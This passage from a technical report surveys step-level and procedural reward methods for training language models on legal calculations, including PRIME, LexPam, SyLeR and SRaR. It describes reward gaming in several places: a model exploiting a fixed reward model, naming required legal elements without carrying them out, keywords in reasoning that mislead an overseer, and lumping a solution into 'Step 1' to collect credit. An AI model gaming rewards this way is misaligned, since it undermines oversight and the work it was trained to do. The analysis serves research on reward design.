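Those experiments used the step rewards only to choose among finished solutions. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) uses them for training, in a method called PRIME. In each round, the model writes responses, a program checks the final answers, and an implicit reward model gives every token a reward. According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), PRIME computes advantages directly from these token rewards. It also keeps updating the reward model on the new responses and their answer labels, because a model in training can learn to exploit a fixed reward model.

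Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and report an average improvement of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks over a version that was only fine-tuned. Their model beat the official instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks using a tenth as much training data. But the 15.1% covers the whole reinforcement learning stage, so it does not show how much the step rewards added beyond an outcome reward alone.

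*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that implicit rewards can also generalise worse to unfamiliar text than reward models with a separate scoring output, possibly because they depend more on superficial features of the tokens. In a legal task, a phrase such as "within the policy limit" could earn credit because it was common in correct training responses, even when the claim exceeds the limit.

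### Measuring how much reasoning helps predict the answer

A still cheaper approach needs neither extra continuations nor a separate reward model. It looks at how strongly the model in training favours the correct answer. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, applied this to Chinese law. For a question $q$, reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, they compare the model's average score for the answer's tokens with and without the reasoning:

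$$\Delta Q(r) = \text{logits}_\theta(a \mid q, r) - \text{logits}_\theta(a \mid q), \qquad R_{\text{info}} = R_{\text{legal}} \times \sigma(\Delta Q \cdot T)$$

Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, $R_{\text{legal}}$ is the reward for the answer, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $T$ is 0.2. If $R_{\text{legal}}$ is 1 and $\Delta Q$ is 5, the final reward is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. If the reasoning makes no difference, $\Delta Q$ is 0 and the same answer gets 0.5. A wrong answer with an $R_{\text{legal}}$ of 0 gets 0, however much the reasoning raised the model's confidence.

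Raw scores are an imperfect measure, because reasoning that raised the scores of all possible answers equally would increase $\Delta Q$ without making the correct one more probable. Dai and colleagues still got good results on some tasks when they trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 7,000 legal questions. Including the information gain raised accuracy at predicting prison sentences from 56.2% to 67.1%. Accuracy at calculating sums of money, the task closest to the traffic claims, was 79.4% with the information gain and 79.8% without it.

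*Legal∆* gives the whole chain of reasoning a single number, so it cannot identify which step helped. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the gain after each step. The model has to mark where its steps begin. After step $k$, the researchers append the reference answer $y^*$ and compute the average log-probability of its tokens:

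$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, s_{1:k}, y^*_{<t}), \qquad g_k = \max\Bigl(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Bigr)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $s_{1:k}$ are the steps so far. A step earns a reward $g_k$ only if it makes the answer more probable than it was at any earlier point. Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 5% at the start, then 20%, 10% and 60% after three steps. The first step earns ln(20/5), or 1.39, and the second earns nothing. The third earns ln(60/20), or 1.10. Without the comparison to the earlier peak it would earn ln(60/10), or 1.79, and a model could profit from making the answer less likely and then recovering.

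Wang, Wang and colleagues add up these gains and compare the total with the totals for other responses to the same prompt. In the default version, the resulting advantage applies to every reasoning token, so the step measurements help determine which responses get credit, but not which steps within a response. A variant that credited individual steps averaged 64.4% on four text benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the corresponding default version, with one run of each.

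The full method also rewards correct answers and trains the model to imitate its own correct responses. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO on all eight tasks, by 2.2 to 11 points, again in single runs. The added scoring increased training time by about 7%. Without the answer reward and the imitation, training on step gains averaged 63.0% on the four text benchmarks, slightly below the 63.9% from an answer reward without step gains. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the reference answer more probable.

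### A required step that earns nothing

In the operating-loss claim, suppose that 6 of 8 continuations starting just before the liability finding reach the correct 3,692.92 yuan, and so do 6 of 8 starting just after it. The finding then gets a reward of 6/8 − 6/8 = 0, although a lawful answer has to include it.

With only eight continuations from each point, chance alone would typically make the two estimates differ by about 0.2 even if the true success rate were 75% at both. A single measured difference of zero is therefore weak evidence that the step has no effect. More samples would reveal a small effect if there were one, but a step with no effect would still get no credit.

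A zero can also have a harmless explanation. If nearly all the continuations from before the finding go on to make it anyway, both success rates already include its benefit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, cautions that estimates of this kind do not automatically measure the effect of an intervention. One would have to make the model skip the finding and see how often it still succeeds, as in these made-up figures:

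| | Success before the finding | Success after writing it | Success after skipping it | Credit for writing | Credit for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs the finding | 6/8 | 6/8 | 1/8 | 0 | −5/8 |
| The model does not need it | 6/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 | 0 | 0 |

Training penalises responses that skip the finding, and so keeps the step, only when the model needs the finding to reach the right answer. The model can easily do without it when the facts make it obvious who was mostly at fault, because it will then multiply by 70% whether or not it has written down why.

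The other methods have the same limitation. If correct and wrong responses contain the liability finding equally often, training an implicit reward model should not raise the finding's probability above the fixed copy's, so the log-ratio should stay near zero apart from noise. If the correct sum is equally probable before and after the finding, the information gain is at most ln 1, or zero.

For mathematics, this is a reasonable way to assign credit. Guo, Xu and colleagues count it as a benefit that segment credit can penalise "redundancy or unnecessary portions within successful responses", and their tree version excludes segments with zero advantage from training. By that standard, a legally required finding that does not change the sum is redundant. Such steps may be common, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in solutions to competition problems showed little or no advantage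 over the step before.

All these methods reward a step for helping to reach the answer, whether or not it follows the required procedure. For example, a model might guess, without any analysis, that the party with the insurance usually pays 70%. The guess would earn credit because it would raise the model's chance of getting this claim right.

### When usefulness and compliance coincide

Supporters of these methods can reply that many procedures exist because skipping a step causes mistakes. Applying the cap in the pedestrian's claim is such a step, and it earns credit without a label. A model also often cannot predict whether a check will matter. If the compulsory policy changes the sum in many training claims, the model may learn to examine the policy in every claim, including those where it pays nothing.

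This reply is convincing for steps like the cap, but whether the model learns the wider habit depends on the mix of training claims. A capable model may learn to recognise claims where the check makes no difference and skip it for those. As with GRPO, the credit also disappears once the model gets the sum right every time, with or without the step.

Designers could change the questions so that following the procedure more often helps the model reach the right answer. If the model had to give the insurer's payment as well as the driver's for each claim, a response that ignored the policy would often get part of the answer wrong. This would need a second answer label for each claim but no step labels, and the court documents may already state both sums.

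As with Jia and colleagues' theorem, a designer could instead grade whole responses on how well they follow the procedure, then use one of these methods to divide the grade among the steps. PRIME works only with right-or-wrong outcomes, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out, but *AgentRM* (2025) trains an implicit reward model on graded scores. The liability finding could receive credit if responses that included it got better grades.

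Asking for more sums does not help with duties that do not affect any sum. For example, a court may have to explain to a driver why he bears 70% of the fault, even when everyone already agrees on the sum.

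## Rewarding the presence of required elements

When a court has to state a finding that does not change the sum, a designer can reward the model directly for stating it. The designer lists what each kind of response must contain and gives a little credit for each item that appears. Zhang and colleagues did this in their training method, LexPam, using LexNum, the dataset that contains the two traffic claims.

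### Eleven elements for three kinds of claim

LexNum covers three kinds of civil claim in China: compensation for work injuries, compensation for traffic accidents, and economic compensation, which an employer owes when an employment contract ends. The questions come from court documents in the legal database pkulaw. After extracting the questions, GPT-4o checked whether each one gave enough information to calculate the answer. Reviewers corrected mismatches, then audited 50 examples of each kind. Any error in an audit triggered a re-check of that whole set.

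One question concerns a woman whose death in a traffic accident counted as a work injury. The model must work out how much more death compensation her family should get, given the city's average monthly wage (4,090 yuan), its per capita disposable income (31,195), a funeral subsidy (10,300) and a payment already made (48,140). The reference answer is 575,760 yuan, which is twenty times the disposable income, less the 48,140 already paid. To reach it, the model has to use the income figure rather than the wage and leave out the funeral subsidy.

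For each kind of claim, Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of elements based on legal procedure:

| Claim | Training questions | Test questions | Required elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic compensation | 1,796 | 450 | Compensation type, monthly calculation, compensation calculation |
| Work injury | 774 | 194 | Injury recognition, liability, benefit calculation, insurance, compensation calculation |
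| Traffic accident | 395 | 99 | Liability, insurance, compensation calculation |

Each element is a presence criterion, which a response meets by containing something. A program searches the response for a keyword for each element and computes element coverage, the share of the list that appears:

$$r_{\text{law}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N_j} \omega_{j,i}\, I(k_{j,i}, R), \qquad \omega_{j,i} = \frac{1}{N_j}$$

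Here $R$ is the response, $N_j$ is the number of keywords for claim type $j$, and $I$ is 1 if keyword $k_{j,i}$ appears in $R$ and 0 otherwise. A designer could use the weights $\omega_{j,i}$ to make insurance count for more than liability, but the experiments weight every keyword equally. A traffic response that mentions liability and the calculation but not insurance scores 2/3, and a work-injury response that omits only insurance scores 4/5.

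Coverage is one of three terms in the reward:

$$r_2 = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{law}}$$

The first term depends on whether the final sum matches the reference answer, and the second on whether the reasoning and the answer are in the required places. The two weights of 0.1 come from the June 2025 preprint by Zhang and colleagues. The version published in *Findings of EMNLP* that November gives them only as symbols and links to a code repository.

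If each term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer can receive at most 0.2, even if it names every element, while a right answer receives at least 1. A model therefore can't increase its reward by sacrificing a correct answer to name every element. One traffic keyword adds only 0.033, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify such a difference when all the responses are equally right or wrong.

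### What a keyword match misses

The program checks that a word appears but not how the response uses it. LexPam's printed answer to the operating-loss claim would presumably get full marks for coverage, although it never works out what the policy pays. A response can earn the insurance credit just by restating the facts, because the questions often mention the insurance. If the program looks for the bare words, the phrase "liability insurance" could count as two of the three traffic elements. The paper doesn't print the Chinese keywords, so readers can't tell from it whether this happens.

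Coverage also does not depend on the order of the steps. Suppose again that the compulsory policy paid 2,000 yuan towards the operating loss. A correct response would get 2,292.92, and one that took 70% of the whole loss before subtracting the 2,000 would get 1,692.92. Both responses cover liability, insurance and calculation, so their coverage is the same.

The correctness term would penalise that mistake, because the order changes the sum. It would also penalise a response that named all five work-injury elements but wrongly added the funeral subsidy. Together, the two terms penalise wrong sums and missing words. They don't penalise a response that mentions a step without carrying it out, if the step doesn't affect the sum. A designer most needs a procedural reward for steps that don't affect the sum, since the outcome reward already encourages the others.

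The formula searches the model's output and does not exclude the reasoning between the tags, so a keyword in the reasoning apparently counts as much as one in the text that a court would read. LexPam may therefore put some pressure on the model to include keywords in its reasoning, and an overseer who reads the word "insurance" there would learn less from it.

### Easy questions first, then hard ones

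LexPam trains DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A related 7-billion-parameter model first attempts every training question. The questions it gets right go into an easy set and the rest into a hard set. Training doesn't use the larger model's reasoning, so this split needs only final-answer labels.

The small model trains first on the easy set, with rewards for correctness and format, and then on the hard set, with a reward for coverage added. Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions with a 7-billion-parameter model because a much larger one would have put questions in the easy set that the small model couldn't learn from, and a smaller one would have failed to separate easy from hard. They don't give the sizes of the two sets. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.52% on the test questions, so if it did about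 as well on the training questions, roughly two thirds of them were hard.

Both stages use GRPO with four responses per question, each up to 768 tokens long. The researchers trained the model on two workstation graphics cards and updated only a small set of added parameters. They did not first train it to imitate worked solutions.

### How much of the gain comes from coverage

In the main experiments, each kind of claim had its own model, and the average accuracy gives the three kinds equal weight although they have different numbers of questions. Converting the published percentages back into counts gives this table:

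| Training | Economic (of 450) | Work injury (of 194) | Traffic (of 99) | Total (of 743) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 43 | 18 | 133 | 18.78% |
| Base reward, all questions | 234 | 120 | 38 | 392 | 50.75% |
| Base reward, easy questions only | 252 | 111 | 37 | 400 | 50.20% |
| Base reward, hard questions only | 258 | 127 | 44 | 429 | 55.75% |
| Base reward plus coverage, all questions | 266 | 129 | 46 | 441 | 57.36% |
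| LexPam: two stages, coverage in the second | 292 | 135 | 47 | 474 | 60.65% |

The base reward covers correctness and format. It accounts for most of the improvement, though some of this improvement may come from the model learning to put its answer where the marking program checks for it.

The fairest test of the coverage term compares the two runs that used all the questions in one stage and differed only in the reward. Adding coverage raised the number of correct answers from 392 to 441, a gain of 49 questions or 6.6 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.6 points. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably give a narrower interval, but the paper doesn't include the individual results. The interval for economic compensation alone just excludes zero,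 but those for work injuries and traffic accidents include it, since the gains there were only nine and eight questions.

This interval reflects only the choice of test questions. GRPO samples responses at random, so a second training run could produce a better or worse model, and the paper reports one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs. Accuracy rose for all three kinds of claim, which strengthens the evidence because each comparison used a separately trained pair of models. However, three gains out of three would happen about one time in eight even if the coverage term had no effect. The evidence favours a real effect on accuracy, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

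Splitting the training into two stages added another 33 correct answers, 26 of them on economic compensation and only one on traffic claims. By the same rough calculation, the interval for this gain includes zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the full gain over the base reward, from 50.75% to 60.65%, that both the staging and the legal reward are valuable. But when they removed parts of the method to see what each contributes, they didn't include a two-stage run without the coverage term. If such a run scored 55%, coverage would matter a great deal, but if it scored 60%, coverage would add almost nothing once the questions were in a good order.

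The higher figure is plausible, because the choice of questions alone had a large effect. With the base reward, training on only the hard questions gave 37 more correct answers than training on all of them, compared with a gain of 49 from coverage. Combining the three kinds of claim into one training set helped even more. A single model trained this way with the base reward got 470 questions right (60.06%), four fewer than LexPam. Zhang and colleagues write that this model surpasses LexPam, but their own table shows it slightly behind. Either way, adding questions about other kinds of claim helped about as much as coverage and staging together.

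LexPam did better still on the combined set, with 509 correct answers (64.85%), but again there was no two-stage run without coverage to compare it with. On the combined set, using only the hard questions gave ten fewer correct answers than using the full set, the reverse of the earlier result. Differences of this size between single runs seem to depend a lot on the details.

### Why naming elements might improve the sum

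The optimistic explanation is that writing about insurance makes a model more likely to apply the policy limit. In the pedestrian's claim, for example, a sentence about the compulsory policy could lead the model to apply its limit. Rewarding the keyword would then be a simple way to steer the model towards the relevant reasoning.

Coverage may also have helped by giving the model something to learn from when all four responses to a hard question are wrong. The base reward can distinguish these responses only by format, but the coverage term can favour one that at least sets out a legal calculation.

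Zhang and colleagues trained models on one kind of claim and tested them on another, for example training on economic compensation and testing on traffic accidents. In most of these pairings, the model trained with coverage beat the one trained with the base reward alone. The economic list contains neither liability nor insurance, so if coverage training on that list helped with traffic accidents, it can't have done so by teaching the model to name those two elements. It may have taught a more orderly way of calculating compensation, which would be useful but isn't the same as learning traffic procedure.

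### Whether compliance itself improved

These figures all concern the final sum, but the coverage term was meant to make the model follow the required procedure. To assess that, Zhang and colleagues had four law students rate four models' responses to 40 traffic questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which response. The students rated completeness, meaning whether the response included liability, insurance and compensation, and coverage, meaning whether it dealt properly with the legal elements in the question.

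| Criterion | LexPam | DeepSeek-R1 | DISC-LawLLM | Tailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.69 | 4.62 | 3.89 | 3.19 |
| Coverage | 4.76 | 4.75 | 3.92 | 2.94 |
| Conciseness | 4.66 | 3.63 | 4.58 | 4.74 |
| Average | 4.70 | 4.33 | 4.13 | 3.62 |

Zhang and colleagues printed the wrong answers that two models specialised in law, Tailing and DISC-LawLLM, gave for the operating-loss claim. LexPam beat both by a wide margin on completeness and coverage. But it differs from them in its starting model and in nearly everything about its training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one term of the reward. The students didn't rate the model trained with the base reward alone, so nobody knows whether the coverage term made responses more compliant, less compliant or neither.

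The students gave DeepSeek-R1, which had no training on these elements, almost the same ratings as LexPam on both procedural questions. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' argument that general reasoning models often omit essential legal steps. LexPam's higher average rating comes almost entirely from its responses being shorter and easier to read. DeepSeek-R1 was also more accurate on the full test set, at 73.42%, though it is hundreds of times larger. LexPam's ratings are still good for a small model that a court or law firm could run cheaply, but they don't show that a model needs a reward for naming the elements in order to include them in its responses.

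The students could easily have rated the base-reward model on the same 40 questions. The researchers could also have run their keyword program on every model's test responses and reported the coverage scores, which the paper leaves out. Those scores wouldn't have established real compliance, but they would have shown whether the extra term changed what the model wrote. If the base-reward model already mentioned liability and insurance nearly every time, the term could have raised coverage only slightly.

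The published version doesn't fill these gaps. Its result tables match those in the June preprint, but it drops the preprint's two reward weights and the statement that the models answered at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token.

### Rewarding the form of a legal argument

LexPam's lists are specific to each kind of claim. Other researchers have rewarded a general form of argument that law schools teach for every kind of case. A common form is IRAC, in which the writer states the issue, states the rule, applies the rule to the facts, and concludes.

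*Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* uses this kind of reward to train a model called IRAC-R1. The model first learns to imitate IRAC reasoning written by a stronger model, then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward for the structure. On Bar Exam QA, a set of questions from American bar examinations, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 47.9% to 58.1%. That gain includes both stages, so the imitation stage might have produced much of it. Unlike LexPam, the imitation stage also needs a written example of the reasoning for each training question, although a model writes these examples rather than a lawyer.

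A reward for structure can check that a response has a rule section and an application section, but it needs another source of information to check that the rule is good law and governs the case. A model can write a perfectly formed IRAC answer around the wrong rule. IRAC-R1's accuracy rose to 61.5% when the researchers gave it the correct legal passage, so some of its remaining errors evidently came from not having the right rule.

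A check can measure more than the headings. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) measures what share of the IRAC steps that legal experts wrote for each question appear in a model's reasoning. The benchmark still uses a language model to score separately whether the reasoning is logically coherent. The expert steps make this a far better check than a keyword list, but they are also the expensive labels that a designer hoped to avoid.

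Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SyLeR*, tried something between a keyword match and a judgment of content. Several of these researchers also worked on LexPam. SyLeR trains a model to answer legal questions as a syllogism, with a general rule (the major premise), the facts of the case (the minor premise) and a conclusion. A search system first finds one statute and three past cases relevant to the question. A response that isn't in the form of a syllogism gets a reward of zero. Any other response gets

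$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{sim}(p_{\text{major}}, l) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\operatorname{sim}(p_{\text{major}}, c_i) + \operatorname{sim}(p_{\text{minor}}, x) + \operatorname{rouge}_{\text{sum}}(\hat y, y)$$

where $l$ is the statute, $c_1$ to $c_3$ are the cases, $x$ is the question, $\hat y$ is the model's conclusion and $y$ is the reference answer. The function sim turns two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how closely the lists align. The last term depends on how many words and phrases the conclusion shares with the reference answer.

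SyLeR's reward can therefore score a major premise about the right subject above an irrelevant one, which a check for the heading "major premise" can't do. But a model could earn a high score for the minor premise by copying the question. If the search system retrieves the wrong statute, the reward favours a major premise that resembles the wrong law. Most importantly, the formula adds up separate similarities, and none of them measures whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which is what makes a syllogism valid.

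The SyLeR experiments include a comparison that LexPam's lack. The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning without the two premise terms, rewarding only the conclusion. On questions from China's national legal qualification examination, the answers' overlap with the reference answers, measured by ROUGE-L, was 27.18 before reinforcement learning, 27.52 after training without the premise terms, and 29.56 after training with them, so most of the gain depended on the premise terms. On questions that members of the public had asked lawyers, the corresponding scores were 19.00, 19.76 and 21.11.

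These differences suggest that rewarding the premises can improve the conclusion. However, the measure is shared wording rather than correctness, and the reward included a score of the same kind. SyLeR also had only 100 training questions and 500 test questions in each of the two sets. Human raters gave its responses an average of 4.66 out of 5, against 4.26 for the best of three models trained by imitation. They didn't rate the model trained without the premise terms, so, as with LexPam, the human ratings don't show how the procedural reward affected reasoning quality.

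### Tags and step markers

Some rewards check even less. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) trained medical models to support decisions about hospital patients. Most of the reward comes from grading the content of the response, but two terms cover its form. One requires the reasoning to be separate from the answer, and the other gives partial credit for well-formed tags. Partial credit is useful early in training, when a model may open a tag without closing it, because an all-or-nothing check would score that response the same as one with no tags. Neither term depends on the medical content, so a response that recommends a dangerous dose still earns both in full if its tags are correct.

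A program can also count step markers, such as "Step 1", "First" or "Next", and treat a high count as a sign of step-by-step work. This works in any field because it needs no list of required elements, but it also doesn't check whether the response followed a particular procedure. If three markers earned full credit, a traffic response could get it by splitting one multiplication into three numbered lines without mentioning insurance, while a response that covered liability, insurance and calculation in one paragraph without markers would get no credit.

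Of these checks, LexPam's keyword list is the most closely tied to what the law requires for a specific claim. Well-formed tags and numbered lines make a response easier to read or process automatically, and a designer may want them for that reason, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the model followed the procedure.

### The case for simple checks

Keyword lists are easy to prepare and run. Eleven entries covered all 2,965 of LexNum's training questions, while Lightman and colleagues needed 800,000 step labels for their mathematics problems. A lawyer could probably draft the lists in an afternoon. The program that uses them takes almost no computing time, whereas a judge would have to read all four responses to every question on every pass through the data. For a project with two graphics cards, that difference could determine whether procedural training is feasible.

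Keyword checks are also easy to inspect. The same response always gets the same coverage score, and anyone can search for the words to see why. A lawyer with no knowledge of machine learning can read the traffic list and object that it lacks the order of payment. If the law changes, someone can edit a line of the list. A judge model may respond to tone or length in ways its designers don't notice, but a keyword program ignores style and doesn't reward length for its own sake, since a second mention of insurance earns nothing. LexPam's high rating for conciseness is at least consistent with that.

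The best argument for keyword checks is that they catch omissions. The absence of "insurance" and its common synonyms is much stronger evidence that a response skipped the insurance step than their presence is that it carried out the step. Step labels and credit inferred from final answers can both miss such omissions, but a keyword program catches many of them and takes almost no compute.

This argument supports using the check as a minimum requirement. A court or law firm could run the program on a finished response and send it back if it never mentions insurance, whether or not the model was rewarded for passing the check in training. But the check works best on a model that hasn't been rewarded for passing it, because the reward encourages the model to mention insurance even when it skips the step. A designer who wants to know whether training improved compliance therefore needs another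 measure, such as having a lawyer read a sample of the responses.

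## Grading the content of steps with rubrics, judges and programs

A keyword program gives the same credit to a response that works out what an insurer pays and to one that only mentions insurance. To distinguish between them, a reward must depend on the step's content. Having lawyers read the responses is impractical, because four responses to each of LexNum's 2,965 training questions make nearly 12,000 per pass through the data. Researchers have therefore used a second language model to grade the steps, or had the model write its steps in a form that a program can check.

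### A weighted checklist

A rubric lists criteria for a response and gives each one a weight. A judge, usually a second language model, reads the response and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $M$ is the number of criteria and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The value $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. LexPam's element coverage is a special case, with equal weights and a keyword search as the judge.

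A lawyer might write the rubric below for the operating-loss claim. The last column scores LexPam's printed answer, which mentions the insurance but doesn't work out what the policy pays.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the party with primary responsibility | 2 | Yes |
| States how much of the loss the compulsory policy pays, even if nothing | 3 | No |
| Applies the liable party's share and multiplies correctly | 2 | Yes |
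| Does not invent an insurance payment | 1 | Yes |

The score is (2 + 2 + 1) / 8, or 0.625, whereas the keyword program would presumably give the same response full marks. The last item is an absence criterion, which a response meets by avoiding an error, so a response that never mentioned insurance would earn that point too.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such scores to train models on tasks like medical advice, where a program can't easily check the answer. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, using a reference answer as a guide, and a judge scored the responses against the rubric. Models trained this way did better on a medical benchmark than models trained on a judge's single overall rating.

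The rubric still gives each response a single score, so GRPO gives the vague sentence about insurance the same credit as the correct finding on responsibility.

### From one score per response to one per step

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a single score for a whole solution rewards a wrong step or penalizes a right one. They had a language model judge every step in about 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by a model with 8 billion parameters. In solutions with correct answers, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and half of these solutions had at least one wrong step. In solutions with wrong answers, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were right.

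For the second figure, the judge graded each step as if all earlier steps were correct. If a response put the liable party's share at 60% and then multiplied correctly, the multiplication would count as a right step even if the 60% was wrong. That is a sensible way to assign credit, but the figure doesn't show that half the reasoning behind wrong answers was sound from the start. Xie and colleagues report no human check of this judge.

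Both percentages describe individual responses, and errors in credit can average out over many samples. The diagnostic therefore measures how noisy the credit is, not how often training ends up reinforcing bad steps.

Their method, SRaR, reduces this noise by giving each step its own rubric score. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of 16,560 problems. GPT-5 produced several solutions to each problem, which the researchers sorted into right and wrong using the known answer. GPT-5 then compared the two groups and listed how they differed.

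One problem gives $x + 1/y = 3$ and $y + 1/x = 4$ and asks for $xy + 1/(xy)$. The recommended steps in its rubric are multiplying the two equations, expanding the product correctly, and concluding that the value is 10. The rubric also lists a pitfall, leaving out the 2 that appears in the expansion, and a bonus for never solving for $x$ or $y$ separately. Recommended steps share a total credit of 0.8, pitfalls a total penalty of 1, and bonuses a total credit of 1.

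The model in training must number its steps. For every rubric item, the judge reports whether the solution satisfies it and which step it concerns. A program adds up the credits for step $k$ of response $i$ to get $d_{k,i}$, then compares the total with those for step $k$ in other responses to the same problem:

$$\bar d_{k,i}=\frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},\qquad \hat A_i^{(t)}=\frac{r_{\text{base},i}-\mu_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}+\epsilon}+\bar d_{k,i}$$

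Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits for step $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The reward $r_{\text{base}}$ depends on the final answer and the format, and $t$ is any token in step $k$. The first term of the advantage is ordinary GRPO, and the second applies only to tokens in step $k$.

Suppose the operating-loss claim has three recommended steps: identify the responsible party, state what the policy pays, and multiply. Each is worth 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. Four responses, A to D, cover these in steps 1, 2 and 3. All four identify the right party, but C and D are vague about the policy, and B and D multiply incorrectly.

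| Response | Sum | States what the policy pays | Plain GRPO | SRaR, step 1 | SRaR, step 2 | SRaR, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Yes | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| B | Wrong | Yes | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | Right | No | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| D | Wrong | No | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Plain GRPO would make B's insurance step less likely because of the multiplication error that follows it. SRaR does not penalize that step, and it does not credit C's vague sentence for the correct sum. Step 1 gets only the outcome term because all four responses did equally well on it.

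On six mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% after this training, compared with 69.0% with the same rubrics and judge but one score per response, and 67.3% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used no rubric. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 75.8%, 73.1% and 72.3%, respectively. Using the rubric to score steps instead of whole responses therefore raised the average more than using it to score whole responses had raised it over DAPO, although Xie and colleagues report only one figure per method.

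Xie and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind the answers, which most studies of procedural rewards don't do. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, SRaR's model got 14 right, and an independent judge found no wrong step in any of those solutions. The model trained on response-level rubrics got 12 right, and the judge found a wrong step in two of those. Xie and colleagues report this as a rise in faithful reasoning from 34.5% to 46.7%, but the difference is four solutions.

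In a larger sample from the same competition, 26.5% of SRaR's responses looped through repetitive self-correction, compared with 48.1% under response-level rubrics. Xie and colleagues attribute this looping to the response-level score, which they say rewards visible effort. But the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its responses by the same definition, so that score can't be the only cause.

When the researchers used the raw step credits without comparing responses, average accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the model put its entire solution into "Step 1". That step then received the credit for every item that nearly all responses satisfied. Merging the outcome and rubric terms into one score had a much smaller effect, with accuracy at 72.1%. Xie and colleagues write that keeping the terms separate prevents rubric gaming from inflating a response's advantage, but their formula adds the rubric term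 directly to the advantage.

Two of the researchers checked the judge on 664 rubric items. They agreed with it on whether the solution satisfied the item in 89.3% of cases (kappa 0.76), and on which step the item concerned in 80.7%. *PRO-Step* found much lower agreement, close to chance, on whether a piece of reasoning added anything useful. A question such as "does it expand the product correctly?" leaves less room for opinion, so legal rubrics should probably be as specific.

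### Why a mathematics rubric can miss a legal duty

SRaR compares steps by their number, so it can fail to penalize a response that leaves one out. Suppose response C skips insurance and multiplies in its second step. The judge gives that step about 0.27 for the multiplication, the same as A's second step gets for stating what the policy pays. C has no step for the missing item, so it loses no credit for the omission. A single score for the whole response would be lower for C than for A, because A would meet all three criteria and C only two.

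A designer could fix this by matching steps by topic. Combining the two scores would also work, using a response-level score to penalise omissions and step scores to assign credit to particular steps.

A bigger problem is that GPT-5 wrote the rubric items by comparing solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. This comparison gives no reason to include an item for a liability finding that leaves the sum unchanged, and credit inferred from final answers has the same limitation.

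Even in mathematics, solutions with correct answers satisfied only 74.2% of the recommended steps. Some solutions that missed steps may have used another valid method, which is fine in a competition but may be unlawful when calculating a damages award. To check procedural compliance, someone has to identify the required steps from the statute or guideline.

### Judges that read the rule

In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter judge, CALLM, to check company statements under Australia's Modern Slavery Act, which requires companies to report on slavery risks in their operations and supply chains. The model reads a sentence from a statement, its context and the rules for one of nine criteria, then answers yes or no and gives its reasons. For example, the approval criterion requires that the company's principal governing body itself approved the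 statement, so "considered by the board" is not enough.

The training data labels each sentence yes or no but does not label the reasoning. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, reads the rules and CALLM's reasoning and answer. It returns a score between 0 and 1 based on criteria such as accuracy, clarity and whether the reasoning addresses every relevant rule. The total reward is this score plus one point for the right answer and up to two points for format.

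If the format were perfect, a right answer with reasoning rated 0.2 would earn 3.2 points, and a wrong answer with reasoning rated 0.9 would earn 2.9. The judge's rating affects the reward much more here than the coverage term does in LexPam, where naming every element adds only 0.1 points.

CALLM's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 0.639 over the nine criteria, compared with 0.559 for the same model trained only on format and correctness. The version with the judge scored higher on all nine. It also scored higher on British statements (0.620 against 0.560) and Canadian ones (0.617 against 0.589), although it was trained only on Australian data.

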